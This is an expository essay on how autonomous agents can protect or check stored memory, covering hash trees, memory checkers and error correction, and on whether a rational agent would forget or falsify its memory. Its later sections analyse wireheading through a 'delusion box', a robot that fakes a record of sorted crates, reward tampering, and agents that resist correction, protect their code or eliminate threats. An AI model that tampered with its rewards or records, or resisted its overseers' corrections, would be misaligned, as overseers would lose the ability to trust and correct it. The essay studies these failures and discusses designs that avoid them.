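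*Against Self-Location* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about which possible world is actual from uncertainty about where one is within a single world, which it calls pure self-locating uncertainty. Heads and tails are different worlds, but Monday and Tuesday after tails belong to the same one. A modification-aware agent has both kinds of uncertainty. The universal prior handles the first by giving more weight to simpler programs, and so to simpler worlds, in line with Occam's razor. The agent needs another rule to weight the steps within a program, and Orseau and Ring use the discount for this.

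One option is to extend Occam's razor to the observer's location. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argued that theories of ever larger universes eventually predict nothing unless they also specify where the observer is. A complete theory, in his sense, combines a description of the universe with instructions for finding the observer, and one should prefer the theory with the shortest combined length.

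Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, turned this idea into a probability for an agent's present state. A random program prints a sequence of mental states, and a second random program prints a number n. The probability of a state a is the chance that a is the nth state in the sequence. Leuenberger proves that this equals, up to a constant factor, the chance that a single random program prints a and stops, which is about 2^(−K(a)). This holds because the two programs can be joined into one that prints a, and any program that prints a can also serve as a program for a sequence with a in a simple, fixed place.

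This supports Orseau and Ring's first guess of 2^(−K(m)). Their formula also agrees with that guess up to a constant factor, for any computable discount. The static environment alone contributes roughly 2^(−K(m)), and by a standard theorem about the universal prior, the total is larger by at most a constant factor. So no memory, however long and detailed, can lower the probability of the static environment below a fixed positive number, though that number may be very small.

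But the competing answers to most of these questions differ by constant factors. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, 1/2 and 1/3 differ by a factor of only 1.5, so Leuenberger's theorem can't be used to choose between them. The constant also depends on the choice of universal computer.

The approach is more useful when locations differ greatly in complexity. Leuenberger applies it to the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation because there may be far more simulated people than real ones. He multiplies the number of people of each kind by a factor for how easily a program can find their mental states within the physical world. If the program had to be ten bits longer to find a simulated person than a real one, each simulated person would count for about a thousandth as much. So we aren't necessarily more likely to be simulated even if simulated people outnumber real ones, although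 no one knows how to calculate these factors.

A prior that doesn't favour simple worlds does much worse. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes an observer who knows the initial contents of a gigabyte of memory and treats all arrangements of the rest of the universe as equally likely. The observer can take measurements and store them, so its memory comes to reflect its surroundings. But this prior always favours the weakest connection that fits the measurements, so nothing in memory supports a conclusion about anything else. Even though the observer knows for certain what its memory contained at the start, it has no more reason to trust a generalisation than a Boltzmann brain, which is a brain formed by chance with memories of a past that never happened.

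Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, proposes that an agent should ask only what it will experience next, given its present state, and answer with algorithmic probability. The agent no longer asks where it is, and on this view its state doesn't have to belong to one particular place in one particular world. Müller claims that it should then never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many exist. *Law without law* (2017) defends using algorithmic probability in this way as an extrapolation. The method's predictions agree with our best physical theories wherever those theories apply, so one may try it where they make no predictions.

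The extrapolation is hard to check because, as Müller concedes, only the agent concerned could verify some of these predictions. The proposal also covers what an agent should expect but not what it should do, so it does not resolve Orseau and Ring's regress. An agent that chooses its actions would still need to know how its own policy affects which states follow one another.

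## How can an agent protect or check what it has stored?

Hibbard proposes giving an agent two memories. The first is small, and the environment can neither read nor change it. The second is much larger, holds the agent's history, and is exposed to the environment. The agent keeps a secret key in the first memory and uses it to mark everything it writes to the second. In Orseau and Ring's model, by contrast, the environment does all the writing and no part of the memory is safe.

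### Tags made with a secret key

The mark is a message authentication code, a short tag calculated from the key and the entry. To store "left, 1" as the fifth entry of its record, the agent feeds the key, the number 5 and the entry into a fixed public function and writes the result beside the entry. When it reads the entry later, it repeats the calculation and compares the two tags. If the entry has changed by even one bit, the tags almost certainly differ. An environment without the key can do little better than guess the tag for an altered entry, and a guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts.

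Tags detect changes that the self-consistency test misses, such as a false last observation. They work equally well for an agent that acts at random.

A valid tag proves only that the agent once wrote this entry at this position. The environment can still cut off the end of the record, as it does in Orseau and Ring's proof that it can erase half the past. The tags on the remaining entries stay valid, so the agent continues from the shorter record and tags whatever observation comes next, even if it contradicts one the environment removed.

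A trusted counter solves this problem for an agent that only adds to its record. If the secure memory also holds the number of entries, the agent notices when some are missing. The counter never goes back, so no position gets two different valid entries. Counting a million steps takes only 20 bits. The counter is also a reliable clock, which doesn't rule out invented histories by itself but does when combined with a key, as long as the environment can't forge tags.

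Most practical agents also overwrite what they have stored. MC-AIXI-CTW keeps updating its counts, and a finite-state controller stores only its current state. Suppose an agent walks the corridor every day and records the sign's direction in the same place each time. Yesterday it wrote "left", and today it wrote "right". The environment can save yesterday's entry and its tag, then put both back before the agent reaches the junction. The tag is genuine, so the agent accepts the old entry and turns left. Clarke, Suh and colleagues, in *Towards Constant Bandwidth Overhead Integrity Checking of Untrusted Data*, give this replay attack as the reason a tag calculated from a value and its address is not enough.

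### Checking one entry without reading the rest

The agent could guard against replay by keeping a write counter in trusted memory for each entry in exposed memory, but the trusted memory would then grow with the exposed one. It could instead keep one fingerprint of the whole exposed memory and recompute it before each use. This suits AIXI, which already takes its complete history as input at every step. Any other agent with a million entries would have to read all of them to check a single entry.

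Blum, Evans, Gemmell, Kannan and Naor introduced the memory checker in 1991 and published a fuller paper on it in 1994. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2025), in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, describe it as a way to detect faults in a large untrusted store with the help of a small trusted one. The checker receives the user's requests to read or write an entry and makes its own queries to the untrusted store. If the store works properly, the checker returns the right value. If the store misbehaves in any way, the checker returns the right value or reports a fault, except for a very small probability that it returns a wrong value. Its efficiency depends on the size of the trusted memory and the number of queries per request.

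The usual checker is a hash tree. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short string, and with a good one, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same output. For eight entries, e₁ to e₈, the agent hashes neighbouring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on:

h₁₂ = H(e₁, e₂), h₃₄ = H(e₃, e₄), h₅₆ = H(e₅, e₆), h₇₈ = H(e₇, e₈)

h₁₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), h₅₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)

root = H(h₁₄, h₅₈)

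Only the root goes into trusted memory. To read e₃, the agent takes these steps:

1. It reads e₃ and e₄ and calculates h₃₄.
2. It reads h₁₂ and calculates h₁₄.
3. It reads h₅₈ and calculates the root.
4. It compares the result with the trusted root and accepts e₃ only if they match.

To replace e₃, the agent first runs the same check, then repeats the calculations with the new entry and stores the new hashes and root. If it skipped the check, it could calculate the new root from a false e₄ or a false hash and trust that false value from then on.

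Suppose e₃ contained "left" yesterday and the agent changed it to "right" today. If the environment restores only yesterday's entry, the agent calculates a different h₃₄, and so a different h₁₄ and root. If the environment restores all of yesterday's exposed memory, including the hashes, the agent calculates yesterday's root, but its trusted memory contains today's. The environment could avoid detection only by finding different data with the same hash. Checking one of eight entries takes four reads, and checking one of about a million takes 21.

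The root of a hash tree doesn't need to be secret, because an environment that has read it still can't find other data that would produce it. A key, however, is useless once the environment knows it. So if the agent uses a hash tree, Hibbard's secure memory only has to be unalterable.

### Cheaper reads or cheaper writes

In *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?*, Dwork, Naor and colleagues build a tree from counts and secret-key tags. Each entry carries the number of times the agent has written to it, and each node above carries the sum of the counts below it. The agent keeps the total in trusted memory. If an attacker replaces an entry with an older copy, the copy has a smaller count, so the sums no longer agree.

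Each node can have any number of children, d, and a larger d means fewer levels. In one version, the agent checks the sums only when it reads, so a write involves just the nodes between the entry and the root. In another, the tags link each node to its child, so reading takes little work and the agent checks the sums when it writes. The table gives the approximate number of nodes involved for 2^20 (about a million) entries, ignoring constant factors.

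| Children per node | Levels | Cheap operation | Expensive operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 32 | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2 | 2,048 |

An agent that often consults a map but seldom revises it would choose efficient reads, while an agent that constantly records measurements but rarely looks at them would choose efficient writes.

### How much of the memory has to be trusted?

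Blum and colleagues proved that a checker for a memory of size n needs on the order of log n bits of trusted memory. Naor and Rothblum, in *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*, cite a sharper result by Gemmell and Naor, that the checker needs log n + log(1/ε) bits up to a constant factor, where ε is the probability of error. For a memory of a million bits and an error probability of one in a billion, the two terms are about 20 and 30 bits. These bounds apply even to a checker that reports faults only at the end of a long series of requests.

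A checker that has to vouch for each value immediately needs more. Naor and Rothblum consider an adversary with unlimited computing power. If the trusted memory has s bits and the checker reads q bits of the untrusted memory per request, they prove that

s × q = Ω(n)

The symbol Ω means "at least some fixed positive multiple of". A checker can come close to this limit by dividing the memory into chunks of q bits and keeping a hash of each chunk in trusted memory. For a million bits in chunks of 1,000, this takes 1,000 hashes. A hash tree needs far less trusted memory, but only because it assumes that the adversary can't do enough computing to break the hash function. Naor and Rothblum show that every checker below their limit relies on a similar assumption, that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and nobody has proved that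 they exist.

The environments in a universal prior are programs with no limit on running time. A program that finds two inputs with the same hash by trying every input is short, so the prior gives it a reasonable weight, and a hash tree offers no protection against it. AIXI reads its whole history at every step, so its q is as large as n. A fingerprint made with a secret random key would therefore be enough to check that history, if a designer gave AIXI a trusted place to store the key and the fingerprint.

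Against an adversary with limited computing power, a hash tree makes about log n queries per request. Dwork and colleagues asked whether fewer would do. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns checkers that always query the same locations for a given entry, whatever they find there. If the trusted memory is no larger than n^(1−ε) for some ε above zero, and the length of each word in the untrusted memory is at most a power of log n, then

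q = Ω(log n / log log n)

For a million entries, log n is about 20 and log n / log log n is about 4.6, though the constant factors also matter.

The proof uses a replay attack to send a message. In the simplest case, each stored bit has its own untrusted location. Suppose a user fills the memory with 0s and an attacker copies the untrusted part. The user then stores a random string of n bits by changing the right entries to 1, and the attacker restores the copy. Entries that should be 0 have not changed, so the checker still reads them correctly. For entries that should be 1, the checker reads an old value and must return 1 or report a fault. Anyone with the copy and the new trusted memory can therefore reconstruct the string by treating every fault report as a 1. The copy contains no information about the string, so the trusted memory must contain about n bits, as many as the data it protects.

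Practical checkers use some locations, such as the hashes near the top of the tree, for many entries. Dwork and colleagues reduce these checkers to the simple case by moving the most heavily used locations into trusted memory. This works only if the locations are fixed in advance, so the argument left open whether a checker that chose its locations at random, or based on what it had just read, could use fewer queries.

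Boyle and colleagues closed this gap. For a memory of n bits, let p be the number of trusted bits, and let qᵣ and q_w be the numbers of queries per read and per write. The untrusted memory has m words of w bits each. Their main theorem applies to a checker that answers correctly at least 99 percent of the time when the memory is honest, and that an adversary can fool with a probability of at most 1/(10⁴ · n · qᵣ · 2^(qᵣ)). For some constant C of at most 1,000, and for all n of at least C,

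p ≥ n / (C · qᵣ · q_w · (w + log m))^(C · qᵣ) − log qᵣ − C

If m is at most a power of n, w is at most a power of log n, and q is the larger of qᵣ and q_w, this simplifies to

p ≥ n / (log n)^(O(q))

apart from a negligible term. O(q) stands for at most a constant multiple of q. A trusted memory of n^(1−ε) bits or fewer therefore again requires Ω(log n / log log n) queries. Boyle and colleagues also describe a checker that achieves this rate with a trusted memory that doesn't have to be secret, if one-way functions exist that are hard enough to reverse.

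These results describe how the number of queries grows with the size of the memory. With C = 1,000, the theorem gives a positive bound only for memories of more than 10^3,000 bits, so it can't be used to work out how many queries a real memory needs. It does rule out a method that needs only a fixed number of queries for each read and write, however large the memory. The theorem also limits how far one can shift queries from reads to writes. If every read takes a constant number of queries and the trusted memory is no larger than n^(1−ε), the number of queries per write must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. Nobody knows whether reads must grow in the same way for every checker whose writes take few queries, but Boyle and colleagues prove that they must for checkers with fixed locations.

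### Can the check wait?

An agent that can wait to learn whether its memory was altered avoids the logarithmic overhead. Clarke and colleagues describe a scheme in which the agent keeps two running fingerprints in trusted memory, one of everything it has written and one of everything it has read. Each stored value carries a time stamp. Whenever the agent reads a value, it adds the address, value and time stamp to the read fingerprint, then writes the value back with a new time stamp and adds the new entry to the write fingerprint. For a final check, it reads the whole memory once. If nothing was altered, it has now read everything it wrote exactly once, so the two fingerprints match. If the environment replayed an old value, the agent has read that value twice and never read its replacement, so the fingerprints differ.

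Each operation takes the same amount of work however large the memory is, and only the final check has to read all of it. Clarke and colleagues combine this scheme with a hash tree, so that the check reads only the data used since the previous check. They guarantee that the work never exceeds that of a hash tree alone by more than a set margin, such as 10 percent.

The sources disagree about the security of the earliest version, the log-based scheme of Blum and colleagues. Clarke and colleagues say it could detect random errors but not a deliberate attack, while Dwork and colleagues describe it as secure without any cryptographic assumption.

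Clarke and colleagues designed their scheme for processors that perform millions of operations before they release a result. The processor needs to check its memory only before the release, because nothing leaves the chip until then. The same schedule would suit an agent that plans for a long time between actions, or whose actions are easy to undo. But an agent that checks its memory only after turning at the junction learns too late that someone changed the entry.

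### What a check takes for granted

Anyone who can alter the checking program can make it accept anything, so all the results above assume that the agent's code is intact. They also assume that some part of the memory is trusted and that the agent controls what it writes. If the environment does all the writing, tags and hashes help no more than encryption does.

A check also cannot show whether an entry was accurate when it was stored. If the agent sees a false sign in its environment, it stores what it saw with a correct tag, and the entry passes the check.

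Trusted memory has to be a physical object. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes memory on AI chips that keeps its contents without power and that only one designated component can read or write. It would hold keys and licences, and could support a tamper-proof record of the chip's computations. One suggestion is to put ordinary flash memory in a secure enclosure and filter its power supply, because attackers can cause errors by disturbing the current. Researchers still need to work out how to make such memory reliably persistent and how best to defend it. Hibbard points out that protecting the secure memory would also become an instrumental action for the agent, meaning one that helps it achieve its other goals.

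Even a perfect check only detects tampering. Clarke and colleagues write that an adversary could corrupt the entire memory, and that the only general remedy is to restart the program from the beginning. Detection can still help a great deal. If something inverts the first observation in the three-step game, an agent that treats the entry as blank earns 5/7 of a reward on average, compared with 1/7 for one that believes it.

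Error-correcting codes add enough redundancy to reconstruct damaged data. As Naor and Rothblum explain, they work only if the number of errors is limited, but an adversary may change everything. It can even replace the stored data with an error-free encoding of different data.

### Copies against random damage

Random damage is easier to deal with, because it doesn't aim at anything. Suppose an agent carries one bit down a corridor of 20 steps, and the bit flips with a probability of 0.01 at each step. The bit is correct at the end if it has flipped an even number of times, which has a probability of

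(1 + 0.98^20)/2 ≈ 0.83

Suppose the agent keeps three copies that flip independently, and after each step takes a majority vote and resets all three to the result. A step causes an error only if at least two copies flip, which has probability 3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. Over 20 steps, the probability of success rises to about 0.99. The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that the vote itself never goes wrong.

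| Copies | Vote | Success after 20 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.834 | 0.500 |
| 3 | Only at the end | 0.926 | 0.500 |
| 3 | After every step | 0.994 | 0.775 |
| 5 | After every step | 0.9998 | 0.990 |

Over a long period, frequent repair matters more than the number of copies. Without repair, each copy eventually becomes no more reliable than a random guess, so a vote among the copies can't recover the original information.

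An agent needs fewer copies if each has a tag, because the tags show which copy is damaged. Suppose each copy, including its tag, has a 0.01 probability of being damaged at each step. Two tagged copies fail only if both are damaged in the same step, which has a probability of 0.0001. Three untagged copies fail about three times as often, because the agent needs two undamaged copies for a majority.

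### When the repair mechanism also makes mistakes

In a real machine, the parts that carry out the vote are unreliable too. If a single voting component resets all the copies, one mistake by that component changes every copy at once, and adding more copies doesn't help.

John von Neumann addressed this problem in a 1956 paper on building reliable systems from unreliable components. He stored a bit as a large bundle of copies and used many separate voting components. Each produces one new copy from three existing ones, and the wiring mixes the copies between rounds. Suppose a fraction x of the copies is wrong. Three copies picked at random then have a wrong majority with a probability of 3x² − 2x³. If each component reverses its result with probability ε, the fraction of wrong copies after the next round is

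x′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

If ε = 0.01 and every copy starts out correct, about 1 percent of the copies are wrong after a few rounds. The proportion stays there because the votes remove mistakes as fast as new ones appear. The agent reads the bit by taking the majority value in the bundle. This works for any ε below 1/6. Above that, the fraction of wrong copies drifts to one half whatever the bundle contained at the start, so the agent can no longer recover the bit.

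With finitely many copies, a run of errors will eventually reverse the majority. The average time until that happens grows exponentially with the number of copies, so a moderately large bundle can last longer than any practical use requires.

Von Neumann's mixing requires wires between distant parts of the memory. In the 1970s, Andrei Toom designed a memory that needs only short ones. It is a flat grid of cells, each holding a copy of the bit. At every step, each cell takes the majority of its own value and those of its neighbours to the north and east. A wrong cell at the north-eastern corner of a block of errors has two correct neighbours, so it returns to the correct value, and the cells behind it can then be corrected in the same way. A square of errors three cells wide disappears in five steps if no new errors occur. Toom proved that an infinite grid of this kind keeps its bit forever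 if the error rate is low enough, even if errors produce one value more often than the other.

Many researchers believed that a single line of cells could not do the same, because errors on a line have no corners from which to shrink. Peter Gács published a counterexample in 1986 and a fuller version in 2001. In his design, cells form groups that act as larger cells and correct errors too large for individual cells. These groups form still larger groups, and so on without limit. The construction is far too complicated to be practical, but it shows that even a one-dimensional memory made entirely of unreliable parts can last.

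All three results require errors to be rare and not too strongly coordinated. An adversary that can change most of the cells in one step can reverse the stored bit, and the repair mechanism will then preserve the false value as reliably as it preserved the true one.

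## Would a rational agent choose to forget or to falsify its own memory?

An agent that can protect its memory can often damage it too. Decision theory has a standard argument that a rational agent never gains by losing information, but its conditions often fail. Whether an agent has reason to give itself false memories depends on what its utility function measures.

### Why free information never hurts

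Suppose an agent stands at a junction where one direction yields a payoff of 1 and the other yields 0, and each is equally likely to be the better one. It can also walk back out for a sure 0.6, which is the best it can do without more information. A blurred sign that is right 80 percent of the time raises its expected payoff to 0.8. If the sign were right only 55 percent of the time, the agent would walk out whatever it read, so reading the sign would neither raise nor lower its expected payoff.

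In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note and Hosiasson in a paper of 1931. Let e range over the possible observations and a over the available actions. Then

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[u(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · E[u(a) | e] = maxₐ E[u(a)]

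The left side is the value of observing before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without observing. The inequality holds because an agent that has seen e can still take the action it would have taken without seeing it. The equality holds because an agent's credences after an observation must average to its credences before it, as the proof in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) shows. At the junction, reading the better sign moves the agent's credence in "left" to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so the average is still 1/2.

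An agent that deletes e before it acts gets the value on the right side of the formula instead of the value on the left. It therefore never gains by forgetting, and it loses whenever e would have improved its choice.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three conditions for Good's theorem. The agent's actions must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, its preferences must be consistent over time, and its prior must be a proper probability distribution. The proof also assumes that the agent still has the information when it acts, and that keeping it does not itself lower the agent's utility. A 2021 blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and looks for the fault in the theorem's assumptions.

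The agent must also be able to ignore what it learns. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents that work with a set of probabilities and judge each option by whichever gives it the lowest expected payoff. Free information can harm such an agent if it can't choose a policy that ignores the information. As an invented example, someone offers the agent a ticket for 0.4 that pays 1 if a fair coin has landed heads, an expected gain of 0.1. Before deciding, the agent learns whether this coin matches a second coin, whose bias is completely unknown. If they match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads equals the second coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If they differ, the probability is just as uncertain. The agent assumes the worst and declines the ticket whichever answer it hears, so it would be better off forgetting the answer.

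### When forgetting pays

The simplest reason to forget is a lack of space. Suppose an agent can store only one bit and passes two signs, each showing which of two directions to take at a later turn. Turning correctly is worth 1 at the first turn and 3 at the second. Compared with guessing, remembering the first sign adds 0.5 to the expected payoff and remembering the second adds 1.5, so the agent should overwrite the first with the second. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that the agent gives up nothing to have the information. Here it can keep the first sign only by giving up the second.

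An agent can't always judge the value of its memory entries one at a time. If it should turn left when two signs agree and right when they differ, neither sign is useful without the other. An agent with one bit of memory should store the first sign, then replace it with whether the second sign agreed.

A second reason to forget is that other people respond to what the agent knows. Suppose two farmers expect a flood that will destroy one of their crops, and each crop is equally likely to be lost. The surviving farm will yield 4 tonnes, and each farmer's utility is the square root of the tonnes she ends up with. If they don't share, each has an expected utility of 1. If they agree to split the surviving crop, each gets 2 tonnes and a utility of 1.41. But if one farmer has seen a reliable forecast and her neighbour knows it, the neighbour will refuse to share, because the farmer with the forecast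 would offer to split only if her own farm were about to flood. Seeing the forecast therefore lowers her expected utility from 1.41 to 1, and she could reverse this loss by forgetting it.

She gains only if her neighbour believes she has forgotten. If she pretended to forget, she could share when her own farm was going to flood and refuse when it wasn't, which would give her an average utility of 1.71. Her neighbour therefore has good reason to doubt her, and an agent that can secretly copy its memory would find it even harder to convince anyone.

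Knowledge can also leave an agent worse off when someone predicts its choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open box containing 0.1. A reliable predictor has put 1 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. An agent that follows evidential decision theory leaves the open box and gets 1. But if it looks inside the closed box first, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes whatever it sees. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty. The agent would do better not to look, or to arrange in advance to forget what it saw. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so looking doesn't reduce its payoff.

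A third reason is that a later self may misuse the knowledge. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000), the economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed that a person who gives too much weight to the present may rationally decline free information about the risks of a tempting activity.

For example, suppose a treat gives a pleasure of 1 and later does harm of either 1.5 or 4.5, with equal probability. When the agent plans ahead, it counts the harm in full and wants to abstain in both cases. When the treat is in front of it, it counts only half the harm. If it doesn't know which harm to expect, it counts the average of 3 as 1.5 and abstains. If it knows that the harm is 1.5, it counts this as 0.75 and indulges, which is worth −0.5 with the harm counted in full. Knowing the harm therefore lowers the expected value, as judged in advance, from 0 to −0.25.

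An agent that has already learned how serious a harm is could delete that information. But if it deletes only the news that the harm is mild, and later remembers this habit, it can infer from the gap in its memory that the harm is mild. To prevent this inference, it has to delete the news whether or not the harm is mild.

Some universal agents have the same conflict with their later selves. The reinforcement-learning agent in Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper counts only the rewards of the next m steps. At step 2 it counts a reward at step m + 2 that it ignored at step 1, and it may give up an earlier reward to get it. Judged by the rewards it counts at step 1, the agent would be better off if its later self didn't know about this option. But the agent never finds this out, because it calculates value as if all its later choices will serve the rewards it counts now.

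### The delusion box

An agent may also be able to give itself false information. Ring and Orseau represent this with a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step, the agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box. The rest of the environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation, and the box runs the program on that observation before the agent receives it. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. If the agent chooses a program that alters them, the altered observations go into its history.

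Ring and Orseau argue that three of the four agents they consider would use the box.

The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's credence that it has such a box, and r the average reward it could earn without using the box if it has one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would earn the full reward in every environment without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is 0.67 if r is 0.5, and 0.91 if r is 0.9.

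The goal-seeking agent gets its utility from reaching a goal once, and the value of reaching it halves with each step of delay. It recognises the goal by its observations, so it can have the box show it those observations immediately. If actually reaching the goal would take ten steps longer, a credence of just over 1 in 1,024 that the box exists is enough to make this worthwhile. The prediction-seeking agent has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. Both agents have to replace their real observations and so stop perceiving the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can change its reward and leave its other observations intact.

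The knowledge-seeking agent gets no lasting benefit from the box, since it can't learn anything from observations it planted itself. In the MIRI interview, Orseau distinguished this agent from one that merely tries to predict every possible future. The second kind might jump into a trap where it sees the same thing whatever it does, because it could then predict perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent would see no value in the trap.

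This immunity depends on the agent remembering what it planted, a serious limitation if it can also edit its memory. The three-step game gives a counterexample that is not in Ring and Orseau's paper. Suppose the agent is in environment A and has seen two 0s. Only A fits this record, so the agent's utility is −1/2. If it changes the first 0 to a 1 and keeps no trace of the change, environments B and C fit the record instead, with a total weight of 3/8, and the utility calculated from the record rises to −3/8. A record of two 1s fits none of the three environments and gives the highest possible utility, 0. Under the universal prior, every record fits some environment, but the agent could still lower the total weight as far as it liked by filling its memory with random observations. Its calculated utility would then rise as if it had learned a great deal, even though it would know less than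 before.

### Utility read from memory or from events

The modification-aware agent faces this problem in its most general form, because Orseau and Ring make its utility a function of its next memory state. A simple example, not from their paper, is a robot that can either work, which sorts half the crates that arrive at each step, or edit its memory, which sorts none but leaves a record that all of them are sorted.

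| Action | Share of crates sorted | Share recorded in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edit | 0 | 1 |

If the robot's utility is the share recorded in memory, editing is worth twice as much to it as working. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the robot would spend up to 68 steps preparing the edit, without sorting or recording anything. It would also accept a risk of almost 50 percent that the attempt would destroy it.

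Choosing a different utility function defined on memory wouldn't solve the problem, because a perfect forgery is identical to the memory that perfect work would have left, so any such function gives the two the same utility.

The designer can instead make utility depend on what really happens. The agent's value equation already averages over true histories, and a true history includes the action "edit". The utility function can therefore assign 0.5 to working and 0 to editing, even if both leave the robot with indistinguishable memories. The robot only has to predict what each action would lead to, so it doesn't have to observe the true history. It can also foresee that, after an edit, it would believe the crates were sorted and stop working, which is another reason not to edit.

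Such an agent no longer values false memories for their own sake, but it may still find them useful. In the treat example, an agent that has learned that the harm is mild could record it as severe so that its later self abstains.

### Can a designer make an agent care about the world?

Hibbard proposed utility over events as a solution to the delusion box in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and its utility depends on the state of the environment in that model. An agent that remembers programming the box to show diamonds can attribute the diamonds it sees to the box without concluding that they exist. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one has simpler problems, like a person who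 mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines this idea in a small grid world. The agent sees only four squares and gets a reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to its camera lens, by stepping on a particular square. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent covers all four squares with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area. An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs has reason to move the real diamond, if its model keeps track of real diamonds and the reward function reads the model correctly.

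Neither condition is easy to guarantee. Training a model to predict observations rewards it for representing a fact only if that fact could affect a later observation. In the grid world, trying to add a fifth fake removes all the fakes, so knowing where the real diamonds are helps the model predict later observations. But if an agent could erase part of its memory without a trace, a model trained only on what the agent's memory shows would not be rewarded for representing what was erased.

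A learned model is hard to read because it has no labels. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is 90 percent sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched the model from the first format to the second without changing the reward function, the agent would start to pursue the opposite of its former goal.

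Everitt and colleagues also consider a reward function that depends on the agent's complete history. In the grid world, it could reward the agent only if it took one step up, walked to the right and then stopped, so that tampering would never earn a reward. They consider this impractical, since a designer who knew the right actions could program them directly. This approach also requires an accurate history, so it would not work for an agent that could rewrite its record.

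The agent might also leave its own memory intact and change the people who judge its work. To prevent this, Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes that the agent use its model to simulate how people would value the same course of events before and after an action. If they would have given it 0.4 before the action and 0.9 afterwards, the action has made them easier to please, and the agent assigns the action a value of 0. The strictest version of the rule forbids such an increase at any later time, while two weaker versions forbid an increase on average or an upward trend. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the rule will work, since the agent has to generalise from past actions to new ones, but thinks it may be possible to estimate the probability that it will. The rule could also forbid harmless influence, such as teaching someone to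 enjoy music.

### When does an agent have reason to guard its memory?

Orseau and Ring suggest that editing an intelligent agent's memory might be a particularly effective way to change its behaviour. In the three-step game, changing one observation is enough to send the agent in the other direction, even though its goals stay the same. If the agent knows that someone could do this, it may try to prevent it.

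The reason is the value of information. In that game, the agent loses an average of 1/7 of a reward if its first observation goes blank and 5/7 if someone secretly inverts it, so it should be willing to give up as much as that to prevent each change.

An agent that cares about events has no such reason to resist someone who replaces false entries with true ones, but it has to judge whether the corrections are true. Suppose it is 90 percent sure of an entry, and an engineer says the entry is wrong. If it thinks the engineer is right 99 percent of the time, its credence that the entry is wrong rises from 10 to 92 percent, and it should welcome the correction. If it thinks the engineer is right only 80 percent of the time, its credence rises to just 31 percent, and it should keep the entry. Everitt and colleagues describe the same weakness in agents that learn their goals from people. Such an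 agent ignores updates it judges uninformative, and it may misjudge them if the designer misdescribed how reliable people are.

The agent has reason to resist an engineer who plants a false entry in its memory to steer it, even if the engineer means well. If the engineer records that a door is locked to keep the agent out of a dangerous room, the agent can no longer use the room, which is a loss by its own standards. It would accept the entry in advance only if its utility function gave enough weight to the danger.

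An agent that reads its utility from memory has reason to resist even accurate corrections to that memory. Once the robot has falsely recorded that all the crates are sorted, correcting the record would lower its utility from 1 to 0 for the current step, and making it work honestly from then on would halve its expected utility. It would therefore protect the false record more strongly than it ever protected a true one.

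Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion about an agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box receives the maximum reward for as long as its program stays intact. If its code can only change to a simple program that always sets the box to output 0, the agent gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is unchanged. Its best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. They suggest that the goal-seeking agent might hide, negotiate or eliminate threats before using the box. The prediction-seeking agent has a dilemma, because it must look at the world to avoid danger but makes prediction errors whenever it looks. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, but it needs new observations as well.

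Whether an agent resists correction depends partly on how it plans. Everitt and colleagues compare two designs in a version of the grid world where the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. Both designs evaluate the future with their current reward function, so neither gains by rewriting it to give higher rewards. The first design anticipates that a correction would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. The second plans as if its current reward function would control all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It receives the correction and collects diamonds.

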